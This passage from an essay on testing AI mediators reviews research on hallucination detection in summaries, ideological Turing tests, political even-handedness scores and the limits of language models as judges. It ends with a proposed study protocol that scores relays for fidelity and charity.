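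The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether each summary was consistent with the conversation. In a second version, ChatGPT first listed passages that seemed unsupported, then rated the support for each from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored below 5. In the most elaborate version, ChatGPT searched for each type of error with a separate prompt, including one for circumstantial inferences, which are plausible details that nobody stated.

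The researchers scored each method by its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Method | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Two question-answering checkers | 45–48% | 40–49% |
| Two entailment checkers | 43–51% | 47–50% |
| ChatGPT, one question | 72–73% | 60–62% |
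| ChatGPT, listing and then rating | 72–73% | 64–65% |
| ChatGPT, a separate prompt for each type of error | 74–76% | 68–70% |

The older checkers were no better than guessing. ChatGPT did better, but it had more trouble with summaries by language models than with those by older models. The separate prompts helped especially with circumstantial inferences.

A score of 70% is still too low for a mediator to rely on. A checker could reach it by catching 80% of the faulty summaries and passing 60% of the sound ones. If 23 summaries in 100 are faulty, as GPT-4's were, this checker would flag about 18 of them along with about 31 sound ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Finding the exact unsupported passage was harder. Only 36% of what the best method marked was unsupported, and it found only 31% of what the linguists had marked.

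Entailment checkers also handle hints poorly. They normally label a claim entailed, contradicted or neutral, and they would label both "Dana wants a new boiler" and "Dana is behind on the rent" neutral. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of checking for ignoring intentions, and propose that a model first choose the intention that best explains what somebody said and then reason from it. This helped models win a word game in which one player secretly has a different word from the rest. But each player in the game has a definite identity to discover, whereas Dana may not have decided what to ask for. A checker that settled on the single best explanation could therefore approve a guess about Dana that it should have flagged.

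Newer models are better graders, though the figures aren't comparable. In Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants, GPT-5.2 missed about one failure in five, and GPT-5.4-mini can usually tell when somebody has deliberately made a sentence sound more or less certain. Neither result measures how well a current model separates a clear hint from a plausible guess.

### Asking the party

Dana can say which guess was right. In a test of party approval, a researcher asks whether the person would accept the relay as their own position. Looping uses the same question, but the researcher asks it about the mediator's first draft to find out how often the mediator gets it right unaided.

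People sometimes approve relays carelessly, so the researcher should also plant errors in some of them. Suppose that 100 people each check a relay containing a planted error and 60 of them notice it. If people object to 12 of 100 ordinary relays, the number of faulty ones is probably nearer 20, which is 12 divided by 0.6. This assumes that real errors are about as easy to notice as planted ones and that nobody objects to an accurate relay.

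That second assumption may fail, because Dana might reject an accurate report of an angry remark or accept an argument that Dana never made. The researcher should therefore ask three separate questions. Two concern accuracy, namely whether the relay is what Dana said and whether it is what Dana meant. The third is whether Dana wants Lee to read it.

### Rating summaries of public opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a similar idea on a large scale. Its researchers asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

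- representativeness, or how well it captured the rater's own opinion
- informativeness, or how much varied and detailed information it gave
- neutrality, or whether its language was balanced
- policy approval, or how suitable it was for making decisions.

The raters' own opinions weren't among those summarized, so a low score for representativeness could mean either that the model left out a rater's view or that nobody in the original group held it. The ratings measure how well a summary covers the range of public opinion, but not whether it misreports a particular person. To test a mediator, Dana would have to rate how it relayed Dana's own message.

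The researchers then checked whether models could replace the human raters. They gave models the same opinions, summaries and instructions, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the people's never exceeded 0.4. A small model that the researchers trained on 80% of the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.48 on the remaining 20%, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. These figures are hard to judge because only one person rated each item, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

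The trained judge was also weakest on representativeness, the dimension that matters most for mediation. It ranked the five models in the same order as people did for informativeness, but for representativeness the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.6, which could easily be luck with so few models.

The researchers used this judge to compare 18 models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5-mini scoring highest. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower for representativeness than other people's, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst models. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap between the two groups was about 0.02.

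The gaps were similar, at 0.03 and 0.04, when software was used to identify people with unusual opinions, but these were mostly not the people who felt they were in the minority. Those who felt that way often held common views and expressed them hesitantly. One wrote, "I'm not sure if the tariff policy will have a positive or negative impact". The researchers suggest that summaries overlook such people because they sound less confident. If so, a summary might overlook Dana too. However, the trained judge produced these scores, so part of the gap may come from how it scores hesitant or unusual opinions.

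### Passing for a supporter

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan replied that an experiment could settle this. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. If Caplan's imitation were perfect, he would get only about one vote in six.

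The judges mustn't know who is pretending. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to argue like a liberal reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He said this was partly because they already knew his politics.

People do well at arguing their opponents' side when the judges don't know which side the writer is really on. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Americans wrote 100 words beginning "I'm a DEMOCRAT because..." or "I'm a REPUBLICAN because...", and members of both parties imitated the other convincingly. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, ran the test in the UK with people on opposite sides of three topics. Product on Purpose's summary of the research, *Ideological Turing Test*, lists the topics as Brexit, COVID-19 vaccination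 and veganism, and gives pass rates of 54 to 71%. People who passed were also less inclined to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

This test can help a mediator catch a caricature. If tenants can tell that a landlord wrote "Tenants think they deserve whatever the neighbours have", it probably misrepresents how tenants see things. But the judges know only what people like Dana usually think. An assistant could write a demand for a new boiler that every tenant in the building would believe a tenant wrote, even though Dana wanted a refund.

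An imitation can even seem more genuine than the original. 404 Media describes an experiment with a chatbot trained on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. A sample of 948 people in the UK rated the chatbot's answers as more authentic and coherent than the real speakers' answers. Similarly, a relay might sound more like Dana than Dana's own email does and still get the request wrong.

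### Political even-handedness at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the ideological Turing test among its goals, but it instead measures whether a model's answers to requests from opposite political sides are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Another model checks this by comparing the two answers to each of 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics.

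In November 2025, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% in September 2026 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

These scores measure whether a model puts similar effort into both sides, but they don't test whether people who hold the views would recognize them in what the model wrote. Two essays that oversimplified their positions to the same degree could score well. Likewise, a mediator could treat Dana and Lee equally but misrepresent both by turning Dana's doubt and Lee's reluctance into ultimatums.

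Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research that measures political slant by asking users how they perceive a model's answers. This at least consults people who have their own opinions, but an answer can seem unslanted to readers and still misreport what one side believes. Measuring persuasiveness doesn't test for fair representation either. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write in the voice of American political parties and measured how far its messages changed people's minds, which doesn't show whether the parties' supporters would have recognized their own views in the messages.

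### Asking what the recipient now believes

A relay matters because it shapes what Lee believes about Dana's position. A recipient test would ask Lee, as the other party to the dispute, what that position is and compare the answers with Dana's own. Two experiments have come close to this. Bergen and Kraus compared mediators' estimates of what students cared about with the students' own ratings, and Liu and colleagues checked whether a second copy of a model could recover the position that the first had argued for.

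To run the test, a researcher could first ask Dana some questions privately, such as "What are you asking Lee to do?" and "How likely are you to move out this year?" Several people then take the part of Lee. Some read Dana's original message, others read a relay of it, and all of them predict Dana's answers. The group that reads the original is essential because Dana's message is ambiguous, and even a careful reader will make mistakes.

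Predictions in the form of probabilities can be scored with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the reader gives to answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 for Dana's actual answer and 0 for the others, the score is

B = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose Dana wants a refund, and readers make these invented predictions.

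| What the reader sees | New boiler | Refund | Inspection | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's original message | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.70 |
| The assistant's first summary | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.82 |
| The relay that Dana approved | 2% | 97% | 1% | 0.001 |

The first summary leaves readers much worse informed than Dana's own words would have. The score also depends on how confident readers are, so one who wrongly leans towards a new boiler scores better than one who is wrongly sure of it.

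This test can catch a summary that misleads through selection or emphasis, even if every claim in it is accurate. It also catches a hedge that is technically correct but that readers ignore. However, it can give a lucky guess a high score. If Dana had wanted a new boiler all along, the faulty summary would have scored very well on that question, even though Dana had only hinted at wanting one and may have preferred to be able to deny it.

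The test would also reward a mediator for betraying a confidence. If Dana has told the mediator in private that £100 would be enough, passing this on will greatly improve Lee's predictions. The researcher should therefore use only questions whose answers Dana is willing to share with Lee, and include "I haven't decided" as a possible answer.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A developer who wants to test thousands of relays will probably use a model as the judge. This works badly if the judge misreads messages in the same way as the mediator. For example, a model that takes Dana's "I'm not sure I can go on like this" as a threat may write "Dana will move out" and then, as the judge, mark that claim as something Dana stated.

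A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each mislabel 10% of claims, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 1% of claims. If they always err on the same claims, they will both be wrong on 10%, and their perfect agreement will make the results look reliable.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent than people, but that doesn't show they were more often right. They also sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs.

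In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 models judge language with how well they produce it. In one task, the models answered questions with a false presupposition, like "How old is the current king of France?", and judged whether answers to such questions had accepted the presupposition. Most models were better at judging than at answering. Mistral-7B rejected the presupposition in only 2% of its answers to one set of questions, but judged over 30% of answers correctly.

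GPT-4o's results on the same questions are more worrying for anyone who uses one model as both mediator and judge. It misjudged almost exactly the questions it had answered wrongly itself. Its own answer had been right 97% of the time where it judged correctly, but only 3% of the time where it misjudged. Llama 8B showed the opposite pattern, so a developer can't assume either pattern. In a test of choosing between words such as "the" and "a", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made perfect choices themselves but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate as judges. Sieker and Zarrieß didn't test hints, and they warn that their results may not extend to hints.

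The wording of a dispute may also sway the judge. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions phrased in the terms that one side or the other prefers. Changing only those terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The study did not test how models grade summaries. But if Lee calls the breakdowns "wear and tear" and Dana calls them "neglect", a developer should check that the judge's labels stay the same when the words are swapped.

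### A test protocol for an AI mediator

A developer could combine these methods in one study:

1. People with real but minor disputes write to the other side. Before seeing any relay, they privately record what they are asking for, how firmly they mean it, and what they don't want the other side to know.
2. The AI mediator writes a relay of each message, and so does a professional human mediator. The researchers also make a copy of each relay with one planted error.
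3. Two people who don't know who wrote a relay label its claims and list its omissions. A model can make a first pass, but people also check a random sample of the claims that it accepted.
4. The party goes through the relay and marks each claim as "I said this", "I meant this but didn't say it" or "neither". Some parties get the copy with the planted error, and the researchers tell them about it afterwards.
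5. Other people take the recipient's part. Each reads either the original message or one of the relays, and predicts the party's recorded answers.
6. People who would normally take the party's side, such as other tenants in Dana's case, judge how good a case the relay makes.

Stand-ins are better than real recipients in the fifth step because a bad relay could make a real dispute worse. In some messages, a person should take back an earlier hint, since models often miss this. The researchers should also report the results separately for each side and swap the roles in some messages, so that a landlord complains about a tenant in Dana's words. The mediator isn't neutral if it interprets the same words as a threat from one side and a worry from the other.

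The third, fourth and fifth steps measure fidelity, which is how accurately the relay represents the person. The sixth measures charity, which is how good it makes the person's position look. Averaging the two would hide serious faults, as these invented scores out of ten show.

| Relay | Fidelity | Charity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's three sentences, quoted in full | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| "Dana points out that a new boiler would save you money" | 4 | 10 | 7 |
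| Dana's sentences, followed by that argument as the mediator's own | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The first two relays have the same average, but the second credits Dana with an argument that Dana never made. A developer should therefore set a minimum score for fidelity and reject any relay that contains an invented demand, threat or concession, even if it scores well otherwise. The developer can then use charity to choose among the remaining relays.
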